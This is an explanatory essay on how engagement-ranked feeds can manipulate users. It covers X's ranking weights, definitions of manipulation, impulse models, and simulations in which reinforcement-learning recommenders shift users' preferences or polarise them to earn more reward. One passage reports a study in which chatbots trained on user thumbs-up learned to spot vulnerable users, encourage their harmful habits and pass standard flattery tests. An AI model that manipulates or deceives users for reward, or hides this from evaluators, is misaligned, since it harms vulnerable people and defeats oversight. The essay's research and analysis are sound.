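# How recommender systems can manipulate users against their interests, and how such harms are detected

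## How a feed is ranked, and what counts as manipulating its user

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos or posts, for each user. The result is the user's feed. Many feeds once showed the newest items first. Instagram and Twitter (now X) switched to ranking by predicted engagement in 2016, and Reddit did so in 2021. Engagement is the user activity that a platform records, such as watch time, clicks, likes, shares and return visits. Most large platforms now rank mainly by predicted engagement, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024).

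Critics say that a feed tuned for engagement can manipulate its users, for instance by keeping them watching when they are tired or have lost track of time. Whether they are right depends on what the software computes and how manipulation is defined.

### One request to a feed

When someone opens a social media app, the system cannot score every post on the platform, so it first retrieves a shortlist made up of recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts from strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examine the 2025 version of X's public code and report a shortlist of about 1,700 posts.

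A trained model then estimates what this user would do with each candidate. In the 2025 code it produced 15 probabilities, for a like, a reply, a repost and so on. The version that X released in August 2026 makes about sixty predictions, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author went through the code with the help of AI. Some of the sixty concern unwelcome reactions, such as muting the author or reporting the post, and some are durations, such as the number of seconds the user will spend looking. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

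ranking score = sum over all actions of (weight × predicted probability or duration)

The model learns the probabilities from data, while people at the company choose the weights to reflect what they want the feed to achieve.

After adding up a post's score, the system adjusts it. X's code multiplies the score by 0.75 if the post comes from an account the user doesn't follow. It also reduces the scores of further posts by the same author, the second to 62.5 per cent of its original score and the third to 43.75 per cent. Filters remove posts that the user has already seen or that break the rules. The system then sorts the remaining posts by score, mixes in advertisements and displays the feed.

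The system then logs how the person responds. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes a model that is first trained on three weeks of feed data and then trained further every day, so what people do one day affects its predictions the next. Each post that appeared on someone's screen is one training sample, labelled by whether the person liked it, commented on it, shared it, or stayed on it beyond a set time (a "long dwell"). These labels don't record whether the person was glad afterwards about what they did.

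For a long time, outsiders could see X's ranking code but not the weights it used. Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights in the 2025 code, all set to zero by default because X kept the real values elsewhere. X published working values on 13 August 2026, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article in the Russian trade press. Under these values, copying a link counts 40 times as much as a like. JOPR lists the weights as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, −234 for a report and 0.004 for each second of viewing.

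These weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not events that have already happened. People soon misread them and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. If the model predicts a 10 per cent chance that a user will like a post and a 1 per cent chance that they will reply, each prediction adds 0.05 to the score. Rare actions need large weights to have a noticeable effect. With its large weight, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a report takes about 0.02 off the score.

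Platforms also adjust their ranking weights often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, which discussed Twitter's first code release, in 2023. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's unofficial reading of X's later releases, reports that the weight on a predicted "not interested" moved from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 by December, and gives the weight on a like as 0.708.

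An invented example shows how much a ranking can depend on a single weight. Three videos compete for the top of one user's feed. A like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10 (the ratio of like to reply in X's August code), and only the weight on a second of viewing changes.

| Video | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Expected seconds | Score at 0.002 per second | Score at 0.01 per second |
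|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday clip | 0.30 | 0.05 | 15 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| A cooking lesson | 0.20 | 0.02 | 60 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| A compilation of pressure-washing clips | 0.04 | 0.01 | 150 | 0.44 | 1.64 |

At the lower weight, the friend's video ranks first and the compilation last. The higher weight reverses the whole order, although the videos, the user and the predictions are the same. The compilation ranks first once a second of watching is worth more than about 0.005. Watching for 150 seconds adds the same amount to the score whether the user is delighted or is failing to put the phone down.

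### How engagement becomes revenue

Most large feeds are free to use, and the companies behind them make money by selling places in the feed to advertisers. More scrolling means more places to sell. If, for illustration, every eighth item is an advertisement and advertisers pay $8 per thousand showings, a user who scrolls past 200 items a day sees 25 advertisements and brings in 20 cents. If that user scrolls a fifth less, the company loses 4 cents, and with 100 million such users it loses $4 million a day. Activity also raises revenue indirectly, since each click and pause helps the company guess which advertisement the user will respond to. A service funded by subscriptions has less incentive to keep users scrolling longer, though it still needs them to come back.

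Experiments by the platforms suggest that ranking has a large effect on use. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* collects several. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a semi-chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over the following three months. In an earlier Facebook test the drop was 3 per cent after ten days, and it was still growing when the test ended. Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day. These figures don't show whether people wanted the extra use, since a feed that ranked good posts above dull ones would also raise time spent.

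Even companies that care about the long run steer by the short run, partly because its effects are easier to measure. Watch time responds within days, but the same review says it is hard to estimate how any one weight affects retention, that is, whether users are still around months later.

*Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (2026) uses a small mathematical model to compare a feed that maximises engagement with one that maximises the user's welfare. Both feeds show posts in order from most to least interesting, but once the next post would leave the user worse off, the welfare feed deliberately shows something dull so that the user leaves. The conflict between the company's interest and the user's is therefore over when the user stops, and not, as one might expect, over how posts are ranked. The result is theoretical and assumes a system that knows exactly how much each post is worth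 to the user, which no real system does.

### What manipulation means

Most writers on digital manipulation start from *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which defines manipulation as hidden influence. A persuader appeals openly to another person's power to decide. Someone who coerces removes all the acceptable alternatives but one, so the victim still decides rationally but has only one thing to choose. A manipulator exploits a weakness in how the person decides to steer the decision towards the manipulator's own ends, often but not always by creating false beliefs. A companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), adds that people may lose money this way, but that the deeper harm is to their autonomy, their capacity to make decisions they can recognise as their own.

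One of their examples comes close to a feed. According to press reports they draw on, Uber's app would tell drivers who were trying to log off that they were $10 short of an arbitrary earnings figure. People dislike stopping just short of a goal, and the message used that dislike to benefit Uber, which wanted more cars on the road.

Although the driver could read every word of that message, the intent behind it could still be hidden. Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, uses the philosopher Radim Bělohrad's distinction between the content of an influence and the intent behind it, and argues that only the intent has to be concealed. A gruesome warning on a cigarette packet works on fear, but everyone can tell what it is for. When a tobacco company pays influencers to show its products in their posts, viewers see the cigarette but miss the purpose. A feed resembles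 the second case, because users can see every clip but not why it comes next.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes four criteria for manipulation that can apply even when no designer meant the software to manipulate.

- Incentives. A system has an incentive to influence people in some way if doing so would raise its reward in training. One can draw this as a diagram of causes. If a path runs from the choice of video, through a change in the user, to more watch time later, then the incentive exists. The system may still never act on it, for lack of data or capacity.
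- Intent. This separates a system that reliably acts on such an incentive from one that stumbles into the behaviour by chance. A system has intent, in their sense, if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect its objective. They make no claim that it has a mind.
- Covertness, the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm. On the reading they find most recent, an action harms someone who would have been better off, on balance, without it.

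Carroll and colleagues do not fix one definition out of these, though they think covertness is probably indispensable.

The two accounts disagree about systems that have no intentions of their own, such as ranking models. Carroll and colleagues read Susser and his co-authors as requiring that the influence be intentional. If a model comes to exploit tired users and nobody at the company has noticed, then on Susser's account this isn't manipulation, however bad the result. Carroll and colleagues can still call it manipulation, because they look for intent in the system's pattern of behaviour. One test they discuss is to alter how people respond and see whether the system changes its choices to keep its influence. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) recommends the same approach to European legislators, whose draft ban covered "purposefully manipulative" techniques.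 Under its proposal, it is enough that a system "acts as if" it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly.

A definition of manipulation that doesn't require intent would count a system as a manipulator for showing one bad clip during random exploration. Requiring intent means an auditor has to measure it, and Carroll and colleagues concede that there is no agreed method for doing so. They also mention a middle position from the philosopher Marcia Baron, in which a manipulator must have an aim and be reckless about the means, but need not be aware of manipulating. This suits the company better than the model. A firm that sets a target for watch time and never looks into how the ranking reaches it has an aim and is reckless about the means, and we can say so without deciding whether software has an inner life.

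Whether manipulation must be hidden is also disputed. Franklin and colleagues point out that the target of a guilt trip often knows what is going on, and it works anyway. To cover such cases, manipulation could be defined as any influence that works by a hidden route or by exploiting a weakness, rather than by giving the person reasons. Exploiting a weakness would then have to mean using it for someone else's purpose. Cohen describes an app that helps people quit smoking through peer pressure and emotional appeals. It uses weaknesses, but it counts as persuasion because the user installed it for that purpose and the goal is the user's own.

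Dark patterns are often confused with manipulation by a recommender system. They are deceptive tricks in an interface, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a long search to cancel. Designers usually make them by hand, and anyone can show what is wrong with a screenshot. A feed with no dark patterns can still exploit its users through the order of its items, which a model has learned and which differs from person to person.

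Manipulating a user also differs from showing them harmful content. Nyhan, Griffith and colleagues, in *Vulnerable by Design*, give the example of dieting videos, which may not affect most viewers but may seriously harm someone with an eating disorder. If a person searches for such a video and is harmed by watching it, the search tool has not manipulated them. Conversely, a feed that uses harmless kitten clips to keep someone awake when they are trying to stop watching is manipulating them, and removing harmful content would not prevent this.

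### Three cases

A streaming service that recommends a good film at midnight is not manipulating the viewer on either account. The viewer opened the app to find a film, can see that this is a recommendation, and likes the film. Two of Carroll and colleagues' criteria, incentive and harm, are arguably met, because the service had an incentive and the viewer may be short of sleep tomorrow. But hardly anything is hidden, and the recommendation doesn't exploit a weakness. It would be manipulation if the system had held the film back until midnight because that is when this viewer cannot say no. To find out, one could check whether the system would have recommended the same film at seven in the evening.

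Suppose a feed has learned, without anyone designing it to, which clips keep a tired user watching. Late at night, short clips with an unresolved ending predicted long sessions for this person, so the system ranked them higher. This would be fatigue exploitation, which means gaining engagement because tiredness has weakened someone's control over stopping. The incentive, the covertness and the weakness are all present, and so is the harm if the user needed the sleep. If the pattern is systematic, it meets Carroll and colleagues' criteria. Susser and his co-authors' definition requires a human manipulator, who is present only once the company's analysts have seen the pattern and left it running because the numbers are good. The case is hypothetical, and it would take evidence to show whether any deployed feed behaves like this.

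The third user knows all this and carries on. Most people know that an algorithm picks their videos, but very few could say why a particular clip came up at a particular moment. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a general answer to how much ignorance makes an influence covert. When someone is aware of the influence, they call it persuasion if the person meaningfully assents and coercion if the person does not. Coercion is a poor description of this user's situation, because the definition they cite requires that the person be left with only one acceptable option, and this user could close the app. Someone who understands the trick, wants to stop and keeps scrolling is in the same position as the person being guilt-tripped. Under the wider definition, which includes the phrase "or by exploiting a weakness", that is manipulation even though the user can see it happening. The definition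 does not cover a user who has thought it over and is content to spend the evening this way.

### Three standards for a user's interests

That last contrast depends on what the user wants on reflection, which is one of three standards for judging whether a feed works against someone's interests.

Considered preferences are what a person wants on reflection, as opposed to what they do on impulse. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users, for example, "how much time would you want to spend next month on Facebook?", and use the answer in its ranking. It could also ask people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. With this approach, no outsider has to decide what is good for anybody. But a feed may change what people want on reflection as well as how they behave. After a year of short clips, a user may sincerely want more short clips. This is a preference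 shift, a change in what someone wants caused by what the system has shown them, and calling it harmful requires some idea of how the person would have changed anyway. Platforms also have a conflict of interest when users answer that they want to spend less time on them.

Judging a feed by wellbeing means looking at how well the person's life is going, whatever they say they want. This standard can overrule considered preferences in either direction. Someone may endorse a habit that makes them miserable, or resolve to give up a feed that keeps them in touch with friends. Evidence about wellbeing has to be comparative, and the result depends on what the recommender is compared with. Carroll and colleagues list some possible alternatives to the recommender, including a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's, and no platform at all. The same feed could be harmful compared with no platform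 and beneficial compared with a random feed.

Health is narrower and easier to measure. Lost sleep is a health harm whether or not the user minds. Nyhan and colleagues cite research that links heavy use of video services to health problems in children and adolescents, but their short paper contains no measurements of its own. Its contribution is the argument that a recommender's design can make any user vulnerable for a while. Laws tend to list vulnerable groups, such as children or people with disabilities, which leaves out a healthy adult using a feed at one in the morning.

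Judging a feed by its users' considered preferences, their wellbeing or their health can lead to different conclusions about the same evening. A student who decides at dinner to watch a whole series that night, enjoys it and sleeps four hours has acted on a considered preference and perhaps gained in wellbeing, but has done worse by the standard of health. Considered preference matters most for a charge of manipulation, because manipulation wrongs people by interfering with how they decide, and they can be steered against their own judgment without falling ill. Cohen goes further and holds that covert steering is wrong even when it benefits the person, because it denies them the chance to weigh the aim for themselves. Health is a firmer basis for a claim of injury. To establish manipulation, a researcher who has shown that a feed reduces people's sleep still has to show that they did not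 choose to lose it.

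## How training for engagement can teach a system to exploit users

A ranking model can end up exploiting users even if nobody at the company intends it to. Researchers have described two ways this could happen. The model may learn which items people act on impulsively and rank those items higher. A system that plans several steps ahead may also increase future engagement by changing what users want.

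### Items that trigger impulse

A ranking model's training data don't show whether people watched a clip to the end because they loved it or because they couldn't stop watching, so the model learns to recommend both kinds of clip.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host. A guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. The company in their model is trying to make its users happy, but it fails because it takes what people do as evidence of what they want.

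Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having two selves, an impulsive one ("system 1") and a reflective one ("system 2"). The impulsive self reacts first. If an item appeals to it, the user automatically moves on to the next item. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The researchers treat the reflective self's judgment as the person's actual preference, so their standard is close to considered preference.

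In a simplified version, impulse alone decides whether the user continues. Suppose a feed consists of items of type A, each worth +1 to the reflective self, and the user goes on to another item with probability 0.2. The average session then lasts 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 items and is worth +1.25. Items of type B are worth −0.3 each, but the user continues with probability 0.9, so the average session lasts 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 items and is worth −3. B therefore scores eight times as high as A on items viewed. The system doesn't need to plan ahead to favour B, since a model that predicts only the response to the next item will do so too.

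The full model lets the reflective self decide more, and it has four quantities:

- v, the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested
- W, the value of spending the same time on something else
- q, the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more
- p, the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which the authors call its "moreishness"

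A visit has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of them brings a net gain of v − W. Then the reflective self has had enough, but impulse carries the user through another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W. Adding the two parts gives:

expected value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

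The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing what usually happens next. If the expected value of a visit is negative, the user stays away. In the table, only the moreishness varies, and the other values are invented and held fixed (v = 3, W = 1, q = 0.5).

| Moreishness p | Items per visit | Unwanted items | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
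| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | – | – |

An analyst who sees only the number of items would report steady progress down to the fourth row and have no warning before the user quits. Engagement peaks at the point where the visit has become worthless to the user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when only moreishness varies.

Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the visit lengthens from 2 items to 5 and its value rises from 4 to 10. With p at 0.75 and q at 0.5, a visit is also 5 items long, but its value is only 1. The platform can't distinguish these two cases using only what happens within a session. Longer sessions can also leave users worse off without any loss of self-control. For example, a series of long instructional videos can hold a user longer than one short video that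 would have answered the question. Engagement is still a fairly safe target under some conditions, such as when nothing in the feed is very moreish and all the items are about equally valuable.

This theory doesn't establish how much of a real feed is like type B. Some evidence comes from the platforms. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports that staff from many platforms had found negative correlations between predicted engagement and quality scores, and that they considered this an important problem. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". But a quality score rates the item and doesn't show what a particular viewer wanted. To learn that, researchers have to ask users, as they did in the surveys described in a later section.

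### Systems that plan ahead

In that model, the user's preferences never change. A different kind of exploitation becomes possible when a system's choices affect what the user will want later and its training rewards future as well as immediate engagement.

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a system by trial and error. The system observes a state (for a feed, usually a record of what the user has seen and clicked), takes an action (recommends an item) and gets a numerical reward (a click, say). Training adjusts the policy, the rule that picks the action in each state, to increase

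r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. With γ = 0 the system is short-sighted and only the next click matters. With γ close to 1, it pays to give up a click now for several later.

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, 2023) describes one such system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, which trains its recommender to shorten the time between a user's sessions. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, because there is more material for them or because people who hold them click more reliably. A system that moves users towards those tastes will collect more reward, even though changing users is not part of the objective. A long horizon gives it the opportunity to do this. Carroll and colleagues write in their paper on the criteria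 for manipulation that a recommender can't get a user addicted in a single step, but it might over many.

### Simulated recommenders that change their users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that making a system short-sighted doesn't reliably prevent it from learning to exploit users. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict. They call the second "auto-induced distributional shift" because the algorithm alters the distribution of its own inputs. An incentive to do this is "hidden" if the system doesn't act on it, and a change in the training method can reveal it.

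They tested for hidden incentives with a small game. At every step the learner either cooperates or defects, and its reward is

reward = (1 if it cooperated last time) − ½ × (1 if it cooperates now) − ½

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by half a point but lowers the reward at the next step by a full point. A learner that trains only on its immediate reward should therefore defect, and ordinary learners did. With population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and at intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, many learners cooperated, especially in large populations. Each still trained on its immediate reward, but the selection favoured those that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. One algorithm that trained only on immediate reward, a version of Q-learning (a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will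 bring), kept cooperating in three of five runs even without selection.

Krueger and colleagues tested how the training method affects users in a simulated news recommender. At each step, a user of some type arrives, the recommender chooses which kind of article to put on top, and the user clicks on something. Seeing a topic always increases that type's interest in it, and types that like what they see come back more often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and after a few hundred steps the audience usually consisted of a single type. Above about 60 per cent accuracy, recommenders trained this way changed their users more than equally accurate ones trained normally. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, but population-based training increased it even though the stated goal stayed the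 same.

Krueger and colleagues also tried to remedy this by rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This worked well in the small game but poorly in the news recommender. A company that launches several versions of its ranking and keeps the one with the best figures a month later is selecting in a similar way, although their experiments did not cover that case.

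Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, looked at a system that is supposed to plan ahead. With a causal diagram they showed that such a system has an incentive to change its users' opinions. By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if there is some state s in which

π(s) ≠ π′(s)

Here π is the policy the system learned, and π′ is the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on what users want.

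In their simulation, the system makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A user is just three probabilities of clicking. The "strong left" user, for instance, starts at 0.4 for left-wing posts and 0.1 for each of the others. Based on research suggesting that exposure to the other side can polarise people, the simulation makes partisan users keener on their own side whenever they see a post from the opposite one:

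new chance of clicking on own side = old chance × k, up to a limit of 0.75

where k is random and on average greater than 1.

Exploiting this effect can increase total clicks. Suppose k is 1.1. Showing the strong-left user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 of a click on average, so a system that maximizes only the next click would never do it. But it also raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing post from 0.40 to 0.44. The gain exceeds the loss after eight more left-wing posts, so the switch increases total clicks early in the sequence but not near the end.

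Q-learning found this strategy. In roughly the first quarter of the sequence, the system identified the user's side. In the second quarter it mostly recommended content from the opposing side, which the user rarely clicked, and for the rest of the sequence it recommended content from the user's own side. It did the same with right-wing users, with the sides reversed. Centrists could not be polarised in the simulation, and the system recommended what they liked. It behaved the same way with user profiles that had not occurred in training.

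Tampering also earned the system little extra reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a crude rule that chose sources at random for the first third of its recommendations and then stuck with whichever had done best. The rule earned about as much reward without deliberately polarising anyone, yet repeated training runs kept producing the tampering strategy.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, asked whether a company could predict such changes before launching a recommender and train the system to avoid them. Their simulation represents a user's tastes as a direction, u, and each item as a direction, x. Engagement is u·x, which is large when the two point the same way. Users gradually shift towards tastes that the feed seems likely to satisfy. Users with some tastes make more predictable choices, so a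 recommender can get more engagement from them.

To say which changes are suspicious, one needs a reference policy, meaning some other way of choosing items with which to compare. Carroll and colleagues used two references: the tastes users had at the start, and the tastes they would have developed if the items had been random. They then trained a recommender to maximise

engagement with current tastes + ν₁ × engagement with starting tastes + ν₂ × engagement with tastes after random items

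where the νs are weights, all equal to the first term's in the experiments. Items that appeal only to people whom the feed has already changed score badly on the second and third terms. The results below are averages over 1,000 simulated histories.

| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Same items, by starting tastes | Same items, by tastes after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
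| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, with the extra terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning system got the most engagement by leading users to things they would not have wanted at all when they started. The short-sighted system moved them in the same direction, but less. With the extra terms, the shift largely disappeared, but engagement fell by 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it is hard to imagine a company accepting it voluntarily.

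A real company can't look up its users' tastes, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from records of what users had seen and chosen. The model ranked the recommenders in the right order, but it overrated the bad one, the planning system without the extra terms. When that system trained on the model's simulated users, its true total over the three measures was 3.36, but the model estimated 7.17.

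The use of random items as the reference is also open to dispute. In this simulation they too shifted people's tastes, towards the region opposite the one the trained systems favoured, so they may not show how people would have developed naturally. Other objectives also have problems. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight possible objectives for a system whose users can change, and concludes that each may either allow unwanted influence or be too cautious to be practical.

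### From simulated users to real ones

These simulations show that ordinary training methods can find a strategy of changing the user when one exists and increases the system's reward. They can't show that such a strategy exists on a deployed platform, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which the planning system would act on its incentive. Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated three sources and a session of 30 posts, and they used a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. The large neural networks that platforms use have no such guarantee and may never find the strategy, particularly if its benefits arrive weeks later and are hard to separate from the effects of everything else in a person's life.

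Real people may also resist recommendations. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their own tastes. Under certain conditions in the model, the recommendations eventually have no direct effect on those users' opinions.

Field data can't easily show whether a recommender has changed a user's preferences, because a feed can also change when the system gets evidence of a taste the user already had. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment, explains how this happens. If a system rarely shows someone a certain category, that person has little chance to reveal an interest in it, so the system keeps leaving it out. When a temporary campaign puts the category in the feed, the user's clicks provide the missing information, and the feed can stay different after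 the campaign ends. An outside observer would see new content followed by a lasting change in behaviour, just as if the user's preferences had shifted. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need a measure of the user's tastes that was taken before the exposure and doesn't depend on the feed.

The multi-step route is therefore plausible but unproven. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. One reason, according to their later paper on the criteria for manipulation, is that outsiders need the company's permission to study such effects properly, and companies rarely give it when the results could embarrass them.

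### Recommenders built from language models

Language models change the problem because a recommender built from one can write to users as well as pick items, and because developers can use language models to simulate users in training.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots using a method they describe as standard for recommenders too. They started with a small language model that already had safety training, then repeatedly collected thumbs up or down from simulated users and retrained the model on this feedback. In one setting, users used the chatbot as a therapist, and some rewarded it for approving of harmful habits such as drug use. Even when only 2 per cent of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else proper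 advice.

This makes detection harder, because 98 users out of 100 would report nothing wrong. The retrained models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. The researchers also used another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. However, the vulnerable users were unusually easy for the models to spot, because the researchers had generated background descriptions that hinted at their gullibility. The experiment doesn't show whether a feed could identify such people from their viewing history.

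*Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a roadmap for recommenders that act as agents, describes projects that use language models to imitate users and generate training data for reinforcement learning. This avoids experimenting on real people, but it makes the recommender depend on how realistic the imitation is. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found a fault in such simulators. Their designers assume that a simulated user's activity level affects only how long it browses, not what it likes. In practice, activity level also affected preferences, which distorted the satisfaction scores developers use to judge recommenders. If a simulator's satisfaction scores partly reflect heavy browsing, it is a poor tool for testing whether a feed exploits people.

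*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model that knows a person's values and weaknesses might gradually shift their preferences in commercially valuable directions, which the paper calls "preference laundering". The paper's discussion of this danger includes no measurements of such a shift.

### Whether people leaving corrects the problem

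People can quit a service they regret using, and the company loses money when they do. A company that measures retention might therefore discover that it has been exploiting its users and stop for selfish reasons.

Using quality signals in ranking has sometimes reduced engagement at first but increased it later. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Facebook once removed some of these signals for a random group of users, mainly those that demoted clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements. After a month, the group was more active and viewed about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style", watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group.

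Theoretical models suggest the same. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, 2024) models a platform that can learn what people value by offering several items at a time. If the platform is patient enough, this lets it achieve nearly the best possible result for users and nearly the highest possible engagement at once. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models a user whose interest declines during long use, which gives a platform with long-term goals a reason to suggest breaks.

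Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies track how many people visit as well as how long they stay, because total viewing can fall even when each visitor views more. In the model of the two selves, again with v = 3 and q = 0.5, suppose users differ in what else they could be doing, so that W is spread evenly between 0.5 and 2. With moreishness at 0.5, everyone visits and views 3 items on average. At 0.8, each visitor views 6 on average, but a visit is worthwhile only for the third of users whose W is below 1, so total viewing falls by a third.

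That takes time, but companies typically test a change for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. In Facebook's case, a test that short would have given the wrong answer. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) describes a related error. After a change, the mix of users shifts slowly as some kinds of people leave and others join, and a test that ends before the mix settles can give misleading results about the new algorithm.

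Some companies now build longer-term signals into the ranking. For two months in 2025, Pinterest tested a ranking that takes into account whether people return to things they have saved, with about 12 million users in each group. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that clicks on revisited items rose by 0.95 to 1.42 per cent. Saving something and returning to it looks more like a considered choice than watching the next clip does. Another Pinterest paper, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), describes rewards for deeper sessions and for uses new to the person, along with signals of negative engagement, and reports gains in engagement and retention. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) treated "tolerance", the time people spend on items they turn out not to care for, as a separate signal on a Chinese video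 service. Seven-day retention rose by 0.67 per cent in one test and 0.36 per cent in another, which suggests that having people sit through unwanted items is not good for business.

None of these studies shows that a user who stays is well served. In the two-selves model, the threat of users leaving only stops a visit from becoming worse than no visit at all. A company that maximises engagement can sacrifice any benefit beyond that, and the people who stay longest on a bad feed are those with the least to do elsewhere. Even this limited protection assumes that users correctly predict how a visit will go. Someone who opens the app every night intending to stay five minutes, stays an hour and never learns from it will count as a loyal user. Some visits also begin without any decision by the reflective self, as when a friend's message contains a clip. Retention is no substitute for measuring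 wellbeing directly, but doing so is difficult because, as the review of platform evidence found, ranking changes seldom affect satisfaction or wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect.

Retention is an even weaker check on preference shift. It works when people notice that a service is bad for them and leave, but people whose tastes have moved towards what the feed supplies have no reason to leave. Training on retention also gives the system a longer horizon, which in the simulations made changing the user worthwhile. A company that switches from clicks to retention may therefore reduce the exploitation of impulse but strengthen the system's incentive to change users. To check, the company could keep a randomly chosen group of users on a feed not trained on retention, follow them and the other users for a year or more, and compare what each group says it wants and how many people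 stay.

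## How tiredness and late hours can be exploited

A recommender system would exploit tiredness in a loop. It would detect signs that someone is tired, such as the hour, the length of the session or slower scrolling, and use them to change how it ranks items. The person would then stay up later than they meant to, which would make them more tired the next evening and easier to keep on the platform.

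Public evidence supports parts of this loop. At least one deployed system ranks items differently by time of day, and a large experiment found that a tiny change to a night-time feed raised late-night use for weeks. But no public study shows a deployed system serving different items because its users are tired.

### Signs of a tired user

The easiest sign to collect is the time. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Interest Clock*, describe how the Chinese company ByteDance uses it in the ranking of its Douyin Music app. For each candidate song, the system searches up to about ten thousand of the listener's past actions and keeps the 100 most relevant, where

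relevance = similarity of the two items + s(difference in clock time)

The difference ignores the date, so 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. are always two hours apart. The function s is a small neural network that learns how much closeness in time should count.

Suppose it is 12:30 a.m., and the listener has previously played two songs that each have a similarity of 0.5 to the candidate, one at 11:50 p.m. and the other at 12:30 p.m. Suppose also that s adds 0.4 for a gap of 40 minutes and subtracts 0.4 for a gap of 12 hours (the numbers are invented). The two plays then score 0.9 and 0.1. The system converts scores to weights with an exponential function, so the late-night play counts about 2.2 times as much as the afternoon one. Past listening around midnight therefore has more influence on what the listener gets at midnight now.

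ByteDance tested this on users for more than a month. The number of days on which people used the app rose by 0.122 per cent, and dislikes fell by 0.683 per cent. A change to the app's algorithms typically raises the number of days of use by about 0.05 per cent.

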